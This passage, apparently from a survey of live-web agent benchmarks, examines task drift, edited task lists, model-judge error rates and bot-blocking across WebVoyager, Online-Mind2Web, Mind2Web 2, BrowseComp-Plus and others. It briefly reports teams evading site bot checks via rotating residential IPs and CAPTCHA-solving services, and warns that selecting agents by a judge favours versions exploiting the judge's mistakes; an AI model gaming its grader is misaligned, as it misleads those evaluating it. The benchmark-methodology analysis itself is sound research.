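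The effect on Browser Use's actual score is unknown because nobody has published the judge's error rate on the agent's successes. With a success rate near 90%, the agent has few real failures that a judge could pass by mistake, so the inflation is probably smaller than in the example.

### The five-star cookie recipe

Rewording a task can make the benchmark easier and, unlike removing one, leaves the number of tasks the same. One original task asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe that met a time limit, and Skyvern changed the required rating to at least 4.5 stars. Akkil and colleagues point out that a recipe with a perfect rating is much harder to find and often requires going through several pages of search results.

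Skyvern's announcement describes its changes as minor updates. It mentions eight removed tasks, including one about when the Apple Vision Pro headset would be released (it was already on sale). It also mentions new dates and answers for flight and hotel tasks. The announcement doesn't mention the cookie recipe, but it links to a full list of the changes. Other companies may have made similar edits without publishing them, so the task counts in the table probably understate how much the lists differ.

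Zunic also gives chocolate chip cookie recipes as an example of something agents couldn't find. If he means the same task, Browser Use treated it as impossible and Skyvern made it easier. Both are understandable responses to a search that returns nothing useful, but an agent that went through the results and found a five-star recipe would gain no advantage on either company's list.

Edited task lists are still in use now that scores are close to 100%. In October 2026, the top entry on Steel.dev's leaderboard was browser-control, a tool that lets a language model operate a browser, used with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It completed 610 of 615 tasks, or 99.19%. The test left out 28 of the original 643 tasks, so the choice of tasks could affect the score more than the agent's 5 failures did. An earlier Claude model with the same tool scored 90.41% in a set-up with 47 edited prompts. The leaderboard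 also includes a score for the agent Notte based on only 30 tasks, each run eight times.

Some prominent comparisons also rely on small samples. When OpenAI announced the model behind Operator, it compared the model's score of 87% with 56% for the best earlier agent of the same general kind. Steel.dev lists a matching 56% for Anthropic's computer-use agent, from a test by Kura on 50 of its 602 tasks. The 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 42% to 70%. Operator was very likely better, but its lead could have been much smaller or larger than 31 points.

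### Filling in the dates on test day

Akkil and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark as Emergence WebVoyager. It has 535 tasks, with 45 that start from a search engine and 35 for each of the other 14 websites. They replaced tasks that needed little browsing with harder ones, and about 10% of the new list requires deeper reasoning, longer navigation or information that changes over time.

Relative dates replace the fixed ones. A task that asked for a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024 now asks for a stay from 20 to 24 days after the test, and a script fills in the actual dates just before the run. The dates never expire, and the agent never has to click more than a month or so ahead in the calendar. Prices and vacancies still vary, so a test in early December, which asks for a room in Bali over Christmas, may be harder than one that asks for a room in May.

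Every task also names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. The locksmith task now asks for businesses open at 10 a.m., so its answer no longer depends on when the test starts. The new version also asks the agent to find a hotel instead of "book" one, since finding one was all the agent was meant to do.

Akkil and colleagues allow a person to step in during a run only to clear a CAPTCHA on a website that the task needs. They let testers repeat a run after a CAPTCHA, a request limit or a temporary outage, but not after an error by the agent, including a bug in its software. They also recommend using a US IP address and ask testers to record a video of each run.

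Two researchers grade each run using written criteria for that task, and they agreed 95.9% of the time. That can't be compared directly with the kappa of about 0.7 among He and colleagues' annotators, because kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is common when both graders pass most runs. If both pass 68.6% of runs, the success rate in the team's own test, they would agree 57% of the time by chance, and 95.9% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.9. The clearer tasks and criteria seem to have removed most of the disagreement, although the two teams of annotators also judged different agents.

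None of this stops websites from changing. A script can replace a date, but it can't restore a search filter that Booking removes, so someone still has to maintain the task list. The replacement tasks also involve a trade-off. In one, the agent has to find a profit forecast in Adobe's press release about the last quarter of 2023. The answer will never change, but newer models are more likely to have seen it in training.

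Akkil and colleagues also propose that when a task becomes impossible, the maintainers should formally remove it and recalculate every earlier score without it. This would keep all scores based on the same tasks, but it only works if developers publish their results for each task. Browserbase has taken a step in that direction by publishing 3,772 human-checked runs, including failures, from its tests on WebVoyager and another live-web benchmark.

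### Operator's 68.6%

Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their version, and it completed 68.6% of the tasks, or about 367 of 535. It solved every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking. OpenAI had reported 87% on the original benchmark. The 18-point gap can't be confidently attributed to site drift, because many other things also changed between the two tests.

The easy tasks can explain part of the gap. If they made up 15% of OpenAI's list and Operator solved them all, its success rate on the rest was about 85%. If the new list has no easy tasks, and Operator fails all of the harder tasks that make up a tenth of it but does as well as before on the others, its score would be about 76%. Even under this extreme assumption, more than seven points remain unexplained.

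The graders were different too. OpenAI used GPT-4o, the most lenient of the three models that He and colleagues compared. Their GPT-4V agent scored 63.0% when GPT-4o graded it and 59.1% when people did. GPT-4o also favoured the agent built on itself, and Operator's model uses GPT-4o's vision, according to Steel.dev. Although GPT-4o agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4V did, switching from GPT-4o to human graders could plausibly lower Operator's score by several points.

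The new rule against using other websites may have lowered its score more. Random variation also matters, because a success rate measured on 535 tasks has a margin of error of about four percentage points.

Website changes such as redesigned pages or stricter blocking may have contributed to the gap. The example dates in the paper, 20 to 24 May 2025, suggest the test took place a few months after OpenAI's. But OpenAI had removed the tasks it considered broken, and Akkil and colleagues had replaced the outdated dates, so expired tasks can't account for much of the gap. Running Operator on both lists in the same week would have shown how much of the difference came from the new tasks and rules. OpenAI's note doesn't identify the 35 removed tasks, so other researchers couldn't have recreated its list exactly.

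### 22% out of date

In November 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues reported in *WebHarbor* that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks outdated, or about 141 tasks. They build copies of websites for testing agents, so they have a reason to emphasise the problems of live sites. They also don't explain how they counted the outdated tasks, so it is hard to know what they included.

The main uncertainty is whether the 141 tasks include the 75 or so with fixed dates. If they do, up to 66 others have broken for different reasons, such as redesigns or removed functions. If the 141 covers only tasks affected by changes to the websites, the dated tasks are additional, and as much as a third of the original list may no longer work as written.

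Recent scores suggest that many outdated tasks can be repaired. In June 2026, browser-control completed 610 tasks, or 95% of the original list. It could have completed at most 78% if 22% of the tasks were beyond repair. Unless the judge passed runs it should have failed, new dates or small changes in wording must have fixed many of the outdated tasks. The 22% is therefore better understood as the share of tasks that need attention before a test than as the share that is permanently unusable.

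If the 141 outdated tasks on the 2024 list were left unrepaired, an agent could legitimately score at most about 78%. Deleting them instead would raise the share of easy tasks from 15% to 19%, if none of the deleted tasks were easy.

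## Online-Mind2Web and the replacement of outdated tasks

Online-Mind2Web is a live-web benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 websites, released in April 2025 by researchers at Ohio State University and the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators replace tasks that stop working and log each change, which nobody does for WebVoyager. In about a year, the best reported score rose from 61% to 97%. Agents improved a lot, but the graders, the task list and the browsers also changed.

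### 47% of 650

Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web and checked them against the current websites. Of these, 47%, or about 306 tasks, were invalid or had an outdated recorded path. They call a task invalid if nobody can carry it out any more, because the site has changed its structure or dropped a feature, or because the task itself is out of date.

Online-Mind2Web also excludes ambiguous tasks and sites with strong bot protection. It keeps 167 of the original Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from one another as possible, and rewrites another 24. A further 34 tasks come from Mind2Web-Live, and 75 are new tasks for high-traffic websites. Difficulty depends on how many steps a person needed, with 83 easy tasks (up to five steps), 143 medium (six to ten) and 74 hard (eleven or more).

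The 47% is almost four times the 12% expiry figure from Mind2Web-Live, but the 12% left out dated tasks and those with only a changed path. Xue and colleagues also checked the tasks nearly two years after Mind2Web came out, while the Mind2Web-Live check came after about one. If 12% of the surviving tasks expired each year, about 20% would have expired by then, so dated tasks and changed paths could plausibly account for the rest. Xue and colleagues give a single figure for both kinds of problem, so readers can't work out the split.

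A live-web benchmark loses only the invalid tasks, because an agent can take the new path when a site has changed. The 47% figure therefore reflects how outdated Mind2Web's recordings were, but it overstates how many of its tasks had become unusable.

### What a search engine can solve

Xue and colleagues built a simple agent to find out how much browsing their tasks required. It wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there, without using the site's menus or filters. It solved 51 of 100 WebVoyager tasks but only 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web, including about half of the easy tasks, 18% of the medium ones and 3% of the hard ones. Each difficulty level made up about a third of the Online-Mind2Web sample, and reweighting the results to match the full benchmark gives an overall success rate of about 23%.

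Tasks that need more browsing are probably also more likely to break when a website changes. When a search is enough, the answer only has to be somewhere on the web. One Online-Mind2Web task, quoted in *WebHarbor*, is to find the cheapest used Honda Civic under $25,000 with fewer than 30,000 miles, Apple CarPlay, adaptive cruise control and blind-spot sensors. An agent needs working filters for most of those requirements, and a redesign can move or remove any of the filters.

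### A judge that never reads the answer

Online-Mind2Web has no stored answers. Its automatic grader, WebJudge, is a model judge that works in three steps:

1. A language model reads the task and lists its key points, such as the price limit and the required features of the car.
2. The model describes each screenshot from the run and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. Screenshots rated 3 or higher go on to the next step.
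3. The model reads the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of actions, and returns success or failure.

The second step is needed because runs can be very long. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots for a task, too many for a judge to read at once.

Xue and colleagues left the agent's final answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents don't return one, and because answers often contained invented details that led WebVoyager's judge to pass failed runs. The drawback is that an agent can apply every filter correctly, report the wrong price and still pass.

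Like WebVoyager's judge, WebJudge handles changing content well. Its instructions are to pass a run that performs the right search and finds nothing, so a task remains usable when a product sells out.

A removed filter is a bigger problem. Under the instructions, an agent must apply certain requirements using the site's filters, and typing them all into the search box counts as a failure. If a car site drops its mileage filter, an agent that finds the right car by reading the listings could fail, unless the page already shows every available car.

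WebJudge also makes mistakes. Running on OpenAI's o4-mini model, it matched human judgments on 85.7% of runs across six agents, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge on the same model. Many of its errors cancelled out, so its success rates differed from the human ones by only 3.8 percentage points on average.

WebJudge's errors canceled out more for some agents than for others. The published percentages imply that it rejected about 29 of the 184 Operator runs that people passed, and accepted about 20 of the 116 that people failed. For Anthropic's computer-use agent with Claude 3.7, it rejected about 40 of the 169 runs that people passed and accepted 13 of the 131 that people failed. As a result, Operator's success rate was 11 percentage points higher than Claude's under WebJudge, compared with 5 points higher under human evaluation.

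If WebJudge wrongly failed successful runs at these error rates, an agent that completed every task would score only about 76% to 84%.

### 36 tasks replaced in one day

According to the dataset page, the *Online-Mind2Web* maintainers replace outdated or invalid tasks and try to keep each replacement on the same website, with a similar number of steps. They also plan to revise the simple tasks once agents score near the maximum. This would deliberately make the benchmark harder, so later scores would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

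On 3 November 2025 they replaced 36 tasks, or 12% of the list, that either no longer worked or involved sites with CAPTCHAs. (The match with Mind2Web's 12% is a coincidence.) They added a date to each new task's ID to distinguish it from the old one. They had replaced ten more by 2 January 2026, the date of the latest entry in the log. The November replacements included three of the six tasks they had updated in April 2025, which suggests that a few sites cause a disproportionate share of the work.

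The maintainers say they designed the November tasks to allow a fair comparison with earlier results. The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty, so the new tasks are unlikely to be exactly as hard as the old ones. Broken tasks that stayed on the list until someone replaced them distort the comparison more. If all 36 replaced tasks had stopped working by October 2025, an agent that solves 60% of working tasks would have gained seven points in November without any improvement.

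Operator's 61% score needs less correction. Xue and colleagues tested the agent in early 2025, soon after checking the tasks, so most of the 36 probably still worked.

As with WebVoyager, a fairer comparison would use only the tasks that every agent faced. According to the log, the maintainers have updated 49 tasks at least once, which leaves 251. OSU NLP, the Ohio State group that runs the official leaderboard, publishes its human and automatic verdicts for each task, so researchers could score agents on just those 251. This would remove the effect of the replacements, but not the effect of redesigns to the sites that the remaining tasks use.

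### From 61% to 97%

In Xue and colleagues' original test, human graders gave Operator 61.3% and Claude 3.7 56.3%. The other four agents scored about 30%.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, then tested a range of models on Online-Mind2Web at Princeton, using two harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use. The best result on Princeton's leaderboard page, *Online Mind2Web*, is 42.3%, for SeeAct with OpenAI's GPT-5. That is 19 points below Operator, even though GPT-5 is the newer model. SeeAct dates from early 2024, and its design may have lowered the score. The run may also have included dead tasks, since the paper came out in October 2025. If it included all 36 dead tasks, the agent solved 127 of the other 264, or 48%. Princeton has since stopped adding new models.

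The 97% came from Browser Use in spring 2026. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, its chief executive, Müller, compares it with 93% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 88% for ByteDance's UI-TARS-2. No higher score seems to have appeared since. Steel.dev's undated list of top scores still ranks Browser Use first, and it must date from July 2026 or later because it includes GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that tasks on "the Mind2Web benchmark" finished 1.9 times faster than with GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gain came from an updated harness, and the figure measures speed, so it can't be compared with the 97%.

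Müller describes how the company reached 97%. It had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, repeatedly test and rewrite the web agent. The largest gain came when Claude Code enabled the web agent to write Python programs that extract data from a page. The company also ran the web agent in browsers built to avoid bot detection and replaced the judge.

Browser Use had a good reason to replace WebJudge, which relies on screenshots. Data that a program extracts from a page's code may never appear on the screen, so a correct answer can look invented. Browser Use's own judge is itself an agent, and Müller says the company aligned it with human graders. But the company also used this judge to decide which versions of its agent were better, and repeated selection of this kind favours versions that exploit the judge's mistakes. Müller acknowledges a related danger, that the process fits the agent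 to individual tasks, and says that most of the time he spent merging changes went into rejecting such solutions.

He kept all 300 tasks and published the results and verdicts, so other researchers can regrade the runs. He criticises OpenAI for not publishing the judge, harness or task-level results behind its 93% score. Steel.dev warns on its *Online-Mind2Web* page that the two companies used different judges and that their scores are not directly comparable. Neither is comparable with WebJudge scores if WebJudge would give a perfect agent no more than about 84%.

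### One agent, two scores

Several agents and models have more than one published score on this benchmark, and the differences give an idea of how much the test conditions matter. Some of the pairs below come from a table in *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compiled from earlier papers. The pair for Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, comes from *BrowserForge* (2026) and *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), whose teams each tested the model before training their own versions of it.

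| Agent or model | Higher score | Lower score | Main known difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | Human graders or WebJudge | Steel.dev |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | Human graders or WebJudge | Steel.dev |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 32.0% | SeeAct or, by elimination, the Browser Use harness | *Online Mind2Web* |
| GPT-5 | 57.7% | 41.9% | Marked screenshots and 100 steps, or a text outline of the page and 30 steps | Yang and colleagues |
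| Gemini 3 Flash | 44.8% | 34.8% | 100 steps or 30 | Yang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 25.7% | 17.9% | Different teams, judge models and task subsets | *BrowserForge*; Pham-Dinh and colleagues |

The gaps range from 8 to 16 points. GPT-5 alone has scores from 32% to 58%, a range that spans several places on most leaderboards. Even a published run can be listed with two different scores. Müller's table gives 86% for ABP, a browser tool used with Claude Opus 4.6, and 81% for the agent TinyFish, while Steel.dev lists them at 90.5% and 90.0%.

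WebJudge scored Navigator 14 points and Gemini 12 points lower than human graders did, far more than the average difference of 3.8 points in 2025, so a table that mixes human and WebJudge scores can mislead. *BrowserForge* reports 33% to 38% for its small agents and says that its table uses WebJudge-7B, a version of the judge with a smaller trained model for selecting screenshots. But the same table lists the human-graded scores for Gemini (69.0%) and Navigator (78.7%), which makes the small agents look further behind than they would under a single grader.

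Studies that grade agents with WebJudge don't all run it on the same model either. OSU NLP asks developers to run it on o4-mini, while *FocusMem* (2026) runs it on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The human-graded scores are the clearest evidence of progress. They rose from 61.3% for Operator to 69.0% for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use and 78.7% for Navigator. The harness, step limit and browser could account for part of that rise, but developers also improve these when they build a finished product. Later scores reached 93% and 97%, but the judge changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the last 18 points came from better agents.

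### 38% blocked, and 97% solved

In November 2026, *WebHarbor* reported that bot detection had blocked about 38% of Online-Mind2Web tasks in its experiments, or roughly 114 of the 300. If every team faced the same blocks, no agent could legitimately score more than about 62%.

Browser Use's 97% shows that an agent with the right browser could complete most of those tasks, at least a few months earlier. Whether a site blocks an agent depends on the agent's browser, its IP address and how often it visits, and on the site's own rules, which may have become stricter since then. Online-Mind2Web left out heavily protected sites in 2025 and replaced more tasks because of CAPTCHAs that November, so the 38% comes from a list already filtered twice for blocking.

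Pham-Dinh and colleagues, who published in October 2026, encountered far fewer blocks. They counted a site as blocked if at least half of the runs on it ended with the agent reporting a bot check. Only nine sites, which accounted for 20 tasks, met this criterion. Across two runs of the full list, 36 of 600 attempts (6%) ended with such a report. The true share of blocked attempts is probably somewhat higher, because an agent may give up without mentioning the check.

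Pham-Dinh and colleagues found that bot checks became more common as they sent more requests from one address, so they ran only one attempt on a site at a time and waited two minutes before the next. The difference in pace could explain much of the gap between 6% and 38%, though the two teams also used different browsers and counted blocks differently.

Blocking by websites can lower an agent's score substantially. If blocked tasks count as failures, an agent that solves 80% of the tasks it can reach would score about 50% when sites block 38% of the list, and about 75% when they block 20 of the 300 tasks.

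Teams also disagree about what an agent should do when a site blocks it. *Avenir-Web* (2026) ended a task when its agent met a CAPTCHA, accepting a lower score rather than evading the check. Even so, its developers routed traffic through changing residential IP addresses to get around limits on repeated visits. Yang and colleagues describe a standard protocol that relies on a paid browser service with CAPTCHA solving. Browser Use, the company at the top of the leaderboard, sells that service and so supplies browsers to other teams that take the test.

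Yang and colleagues also report scores that exclude blocked and disconnected runs, to estimate how an agent would do without the paid service. *WebHarbor* excludes such runs too and reports 70.4% for its own agent. It compares this with 67.0% for Yang and colleagues' agent, but that score comes from using the paid service and includes every run. Because the two teams treated blocked tasks differently, the 3.4-point lead means little.

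Leaving out blocked tasks can also change what the benchmark tests. In one of WebHarbor's comparisons, only 139 tasks were valid for all three agents, and in 128 of those the agent's goal was to find information. Results on such a subset provide very little evidence of how well agents fill in forms or make bookings.

### Reporting a score

Counting blocked tasks as failures makes sense for someone choosing a product, who will meet the same bot checks, but a researcher comparing how well two models navigate has more reason to exclude them. A careful report gives both scores. Pham-Dinh and colleagues do this for one of their agents, which scored 25.7% on all 300 tasks and 26.1% on the 280 outside the blocked sites. The scores are close because the agent passed about 4 of the 20 excluded tasks, which suggests that some sites blocked it only part of the time.

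Their rule for exclusions is worth copying. They removed whole websites, never single failed attempts, and chose the sites by how often bot checks appeared, regardless of whether an agent had solved the tasks. They list the nine excluded sites, so another team can repeat the exclusion.

Any live-web score needs to be reported with its date, region, judge and CAPTCHA policy. A full report should also give the step limit, the model that the judge ran on and the version of the task list. The simplest way to identify the version is to publish a verdict for every task ID, since the dates in the newer IDs show which replacement tasks the agent was given.

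## AssistantBench, Mind2Web 2 and BrowseComp-Plus, which try to keep answers valid

Online-Mind2Web's maintainers replace tasks after website changes break them. Other researchers have tried to reduce this problem in advance, without hosting whole websites. AssistantBench uses only questions whose answers should stay the same. Mind2Web 2 lets answers vary and checks them against the pages an agent cites, while BrowseComp-Plus replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

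### Questions whose answers should last

*AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) is a live-web benchmark of 214 tasks that each take a person at least several minutes. The tasks come from 53 people, 35 of them professionals in fields such as biology and geography. The answers are spread over more than 525 pages on 258 websites, and the agent must find the right sites itself.

AssistantBench accepted only tasks with a short answer that a program could check and that was unlikely to change quickly. If the answer depended on when someone asked, a date could be added to the question. One task, for example, is to find which Vanguard fund rose the most between 2013 and 2023. The benchmark stores each task's answer, the addresses of pages that confirm it and an explanation of how to find it.

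These rules exclude much of what people use the web for. Yoran and colleagues rejected a request for Billy Joel tickets under $100 because no stored answer would stay correct. The same problem rules out questions about current prices and hotel vacancies. The rules also exclude bookings, which change something on a site and leave no answer to compare. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent could buy the tickets.

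Models also have more time to learn answers in training when those answers stay valid. GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2% without using the web, twice the 11.1% of the best web agent built on it. Much of the model's 22.2% came from partial credit for near misses, since only 8.3% of its answers were exactly right. The web agent also gave up on most tasks, while the model alone nearly always answered.

### Past their expected lifetime

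Yoran and colleagues sorted the tasks by how long the answers should last. About 93 (43.5%) contain a date that fixes the answer permanently. Another 33 or so have answers that should last several years, such as which park with a playground is closest to a certain museum. The remaining 88 (41.1%) have answers that were unlikely to change within a year but could change later. These include business details such as a gym's class times.

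The benchmark came out in July 2024, so by December 2026 those 88 answers were well over a year past the period the researchers had in mind. No one seems to have published a recheck, so the number of stale reference answers is unknown.

Results in the original paper are a hint that such facts change. When models answered from memory, 15% of their wrong answers were outdated rather than invented, but this is only a handful of cases because the development set had just 33 tasks. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, provide indirect evidence. They checked questions from four other benchmarks with stored answers and found that some answers had gone stale and others had been wrong from the start.

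At least one of the original tasks looks likely to go out of date. It asks which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the United States has the highest IMDb rating, and the answer could change within months because Netflix regularly adds and drops films. Yoran and colleagues also give the task as an example of a template that workers could reuse with other actors, which would create more tasks with the same weakness.

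The scoring rule hides some of this drift. For a number, the score is

max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger ÷ smaller))

where the two numbers are the agent's answer and the stored one. If a gym raises its fee from $40 to $50, an agent that reports the new fee still gets 0.90. But if a different gym becomes the right answer, an agent that names it gets credit only for words that the two names share.

On a small sample, a single stale answer can change the ranking. Princeton HAL's *AssistantBench* leaderboard uses only 33 tasks, the same number as the development set. OpenAI's o3 leads GPT-5 by 38.8% to 35.2%, a gap of about one task. The leaderboard lists each model's release date but not its test date, so readers can't tell how old the stored answers were at the time of the test.

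### A rubric in place of an answer

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) shares some authors with Online-Mind2Web but has 130 new tasks, which ask for a written answer with links to its sources. Of these, 57 explicitly depend on current information, such as product prices. It excludes only answers that change almost constantly, such as exchange rates.

They reasoned that someone who writes a task knows what a correct answer must satisfy, even without knowing the answer. One task asks for five pieces of furniture from IKEA within a budget. The stock and prices may change, but the requirements don't. So each task has its own grading program, called a judge agent, which works through a list of requirements arranged as a tree:

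1. A language model extracts the names, prices and links from the agent's answer.
2. A second call to the model checks each basic requirement and returns 0 or 1. For a claim that needs a source, it reads the text and a screenshot of the cited page.
3. The program combines these marks, from the smallest requirements up to the whole task.

A heading scores 0 if any of its critical requirements fails. Otherwise, it gets the average score of its non-critical requirements, or 1 if it has none.

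In the furniture task, the budget is critical, and so is every requirement for an individual item, such as the wardrobe, but the five items themselves are non-critical. A list with four correct items scores 0.8 if it is within budget and 0 if it is over. Only a score of 1 counts towards the success rate.

The average tree has 50 nodes and the largest has 603. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted the grading programs, and people corrected them in two rounds. Building the tasks and graders took at least 1,000 hours of human work, which helps explain why there are only 130 tasks.

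### Seven errors in 720 checks

Mind2Web 2 tested its judge agents by having a person repeat 720 of the basic checks, on two answers to each of 15 tasks. The person and the judges disagreed 35 times. A developer of the judge agents reviewed these disagreements and attributed 27 to errors by the person and one to two sources that gave different years. The remaining seven were errors by the judges, for a reported accuracy of 99.03%. In four of the seven, the evidence was in a collapsed part of a page that the saved copy didn't show.

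This is good evidence that the individual checks work, but the figure is probably a little high. The person and the judge initially agreed on 95.1% of the checks, and the developer reviewed only the rest, so any mistake that both had made went unnoticed.

The 99% also can't be compared directly with the 85.7% for WebJudge, Online-Mind2Web's grader, because WebJudge gives one verdict on a whole run. The seven errors behind the 99% figure could have affected up to 7 of the 30 answers, or 23%. Some of those answers would have failed anyway, so the share of wrong final verdicts is probably smaller.

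The judge agents check whether a source supports a claim, but not whether the source itself is accurate. An agent could therefore pass by citing an old page with last year's price, unless the task's rubric requires the shop's own page.

### When a cited page changes

Mind2Web 2 saves a copy of every page that an agent cites before grading the answer. This protects the grade from later changes to those pages. Such changes lowered scores when Huang and colleagues regraded old runs.

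But the page is still saved some time after the agent visits it. Suppose an agent correctly reports that a wardrobe costs $149, and IKEA raises the price before the page is saved. The saved copy shows the new price, so the judge rejects the claim and the wardrobe scores 0. The judge's instructions also require it to reject the claim if the page has disappeared. When a site blocks the software that saves pages, a person can open the page and replace the copy, but the replacement is made even later.

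Mind2Web 2 describes its saved copies of web pages as showing the sources as they were when the agent answered. That is true only if the maintainers save the pages promptly. For the 120 private test tasks, outside developers have to send their answers to the maintainers, so the delay depends partly on how soon the developers do so. Saving each page as the agent reads it would remove the delay.

Even with saved pages, a task may be harder in one month than another, for example if IKEA has fewer cheap wardrobes available. A rubric also can't keep a task valid once the information it needs has disappeared from the web. The benchmark's creators promise to review the tasks periodically and replace any that site changes have broken. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* models its maintenance policy on this one and plans to automate its checks only after automatic results consistently match human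 judgments.

### 100,195 documents

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 difficult research questions that OpenAI released in 2025. The answers are short and fixed, but agents look for them on the live web through commercial search services, which can change at any time. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the live web with the same fixed set of documents for every agent.

BrowseComp-Plus first gave OpenAI's o3 each question and its answer and had it look for pages that supported every clue. For 124 questions, o3 provided no usable evidence. For another 137, the team couldn't download at least one of the pages, sometimes because o3 had invented the address. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours checking the remaining 1,005 questions, and 830 passed.

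The team then added documents that would make the right ones harder to find. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the team downloaded up to 100 Google results for each. After they removed duplicates, the collection had 100,195 documents. On average, a question has 6.1 supporting documents and 76 misleading ones.

The supporting documents contain the answers. When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents for each question, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, and people confirmed that the rest were answerable.

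A fixed collection also keeps an answer valid after the facts change. Chen and colleagues describe a question about how many publications a researcher has, with the answer 7. An eighth paper would make that answer outdated on the live web, but the collection's copy of the researcher's homepage will always list seven.

### The search engine's share of the score

Because the documents don't change, Chen and colleagues could vary the search engine alone. With a traditional keyword search, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions. With a neural search model, which matches text by meaning, it answered 70.1%. The choice of search engine can even change which model looks better:

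| Model | Keyword search | Neural search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% |

Gemini scores higher than Claude with keyword search but more than seven points lower with neural search. On the live web, a search company could change how it ranks results without notice, and a researcher might mistake the effect for a difference between agents.

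The results are also easy to reproduce. In November 2026, more than a year after the release, *CORE* (2026) still used all 830 questions and the same 100,195 documents. A new agent can therefore be tested on exactly the same evidence as an old one, although a fair comparison still requires the same search engine and grader.

### What a fixed collection leaves out

BrowseComp-Plus tests research more than browsing. In the main experiments, the agent sends a query and receives the first 512 tokens (a few hundred words) of each of five documents. It can't click through pages, as it could in an archive built for browsing, and it never has to fill in a form or get past a CAPTCHA. The selection process also removed questions whose sources were hard to download, so the remaining sources are probably easier to access than those on the open web.

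The collection is also very small. To test whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues added general web pages until it held 9.8 million documents, which is closer to a hundredfold increase than the tenfold one they report. The score of one open model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 10.4% to 7.1% with neural search and rose from 3.5% to 5.4% with keyword search. The two search methods kept the same ranking, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the small collection. But the gap between them shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. Neither of the two models tested scored above 10.4%, so the test provides little evidence about strong agents.

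Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues tried to move BrowseComp-Plus's questions to a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA had assembled for training language models. Only 80 of the 830 questions passed their checks, including 43 that they had revised. The checks were strict, and their keyword search may have missed some evidence. Still, the low number suggests that BrowseComp-Plus depends heavily on documents collected specifically for its questions.

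Fixed documents also can't stop a model from already knowing the answers. On those 80 questions, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 85.0% with search and 52.5% without any documents. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) uses questions that depend on information from the previous 90 days and checks that older pages can't supply the same evidence. This makes memory less useful, but only until newer models train on that information. It also requires agents to search the live web instead of a fixed set of documents.

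A score on BrowseComp-Plus is therefore good evidence of how well an agent searches and reasons over a known set of documents, but weak evidence of how well it would do on the live web. Zhu and colleagues point out that a fixed collection can't by itself show whether an agent still performs well when conditions change. One option they suggest is to test the same agent on the live web and on snapshots from several dates.

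### The same call, a different result

*DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) measured how often live online tools change without warning. It studied servers that give agents access to services such as databases and market data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The researchers recorded agents completing tasks, then repeated the tool calls from 246 of these recordings and compared the results. They repeated the calls without a language model, so any difference came from the servers.

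Of the 938 calls that completed, 33% returned an identical result and 67% returned a different one. Only 0.4% of calls broke for an identifiable reason, such as a changed interface. Another 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, the breakage rate would be 26%.

The results varied widely by subject:

| Type of server | Completed calls | Identical results |
|---|---|---|
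| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |
| All types, including others | 938 | 33% |

Developer tools often return numbered versions of files, which people rarely rewrite. Many of the scholarly and government servers return ranked search results, which can change whenever someone adds a document. The law servers accounted for almost half of the calls, and without them the overall share of identical results would be about 38%.

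The 67% probably overstates how many stored answers would become wrong, since a result can change without changing the task's answer. Kamiński and colleagues also don't seem to state how much time passed between the recordings and the repeat, so the figure can't be converted into a yearly rate.

It also doesn't measure how fast websites change. These servers send data directly to the agent, without menus or cookie notices that could change. But some of them draw on the same kinds of sources that web agents visit, so their content probably changes in similar ways.

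Kamiński and colleagues grade agents against the recorded results because scores from a live test would depend on the test date and on which subjects came up. The grader checks whether the agent made the necessary calls and obtained the necessary values, in any order that works. But as with Mind2Web's saved pages, an agent fails if it takes a route outside the recording, even one that would have worked on the live server.

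This is one reason the automatic grader is strict. People who reviewed one model's runs would have passed 230 of the 461 that the grader failed, but would have rejected only 26 of the 514 that it passed. It is unclear how many of the 230 involved calls missing from the recordings.

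## WebArena, WARC-Bench and WebHarbor, where researchers host the sites

Fixed documents and recorded calls limit an agent to whatever someone saved. Self-hosted sandboxes such as WebArena avoid this limit by giving the agent working websites. WebArena removed most kinds of site drift, but about a fifth of its tasks had faulty instructions, answers or graders.

### A shop with 90,000 products

Zhou and colleagues chose WebArena's shop, forum, code-hosting site and content manager after sorting about 200 examples from their own browser histories. They built each from open-source software that many real sites use, and filled most of them with data from real sites. The shop has about 90,000 products and the forum has 127,390 posts. Agents can also use a map of the northeastern United States and a copy of Wikipedia from May 2023.

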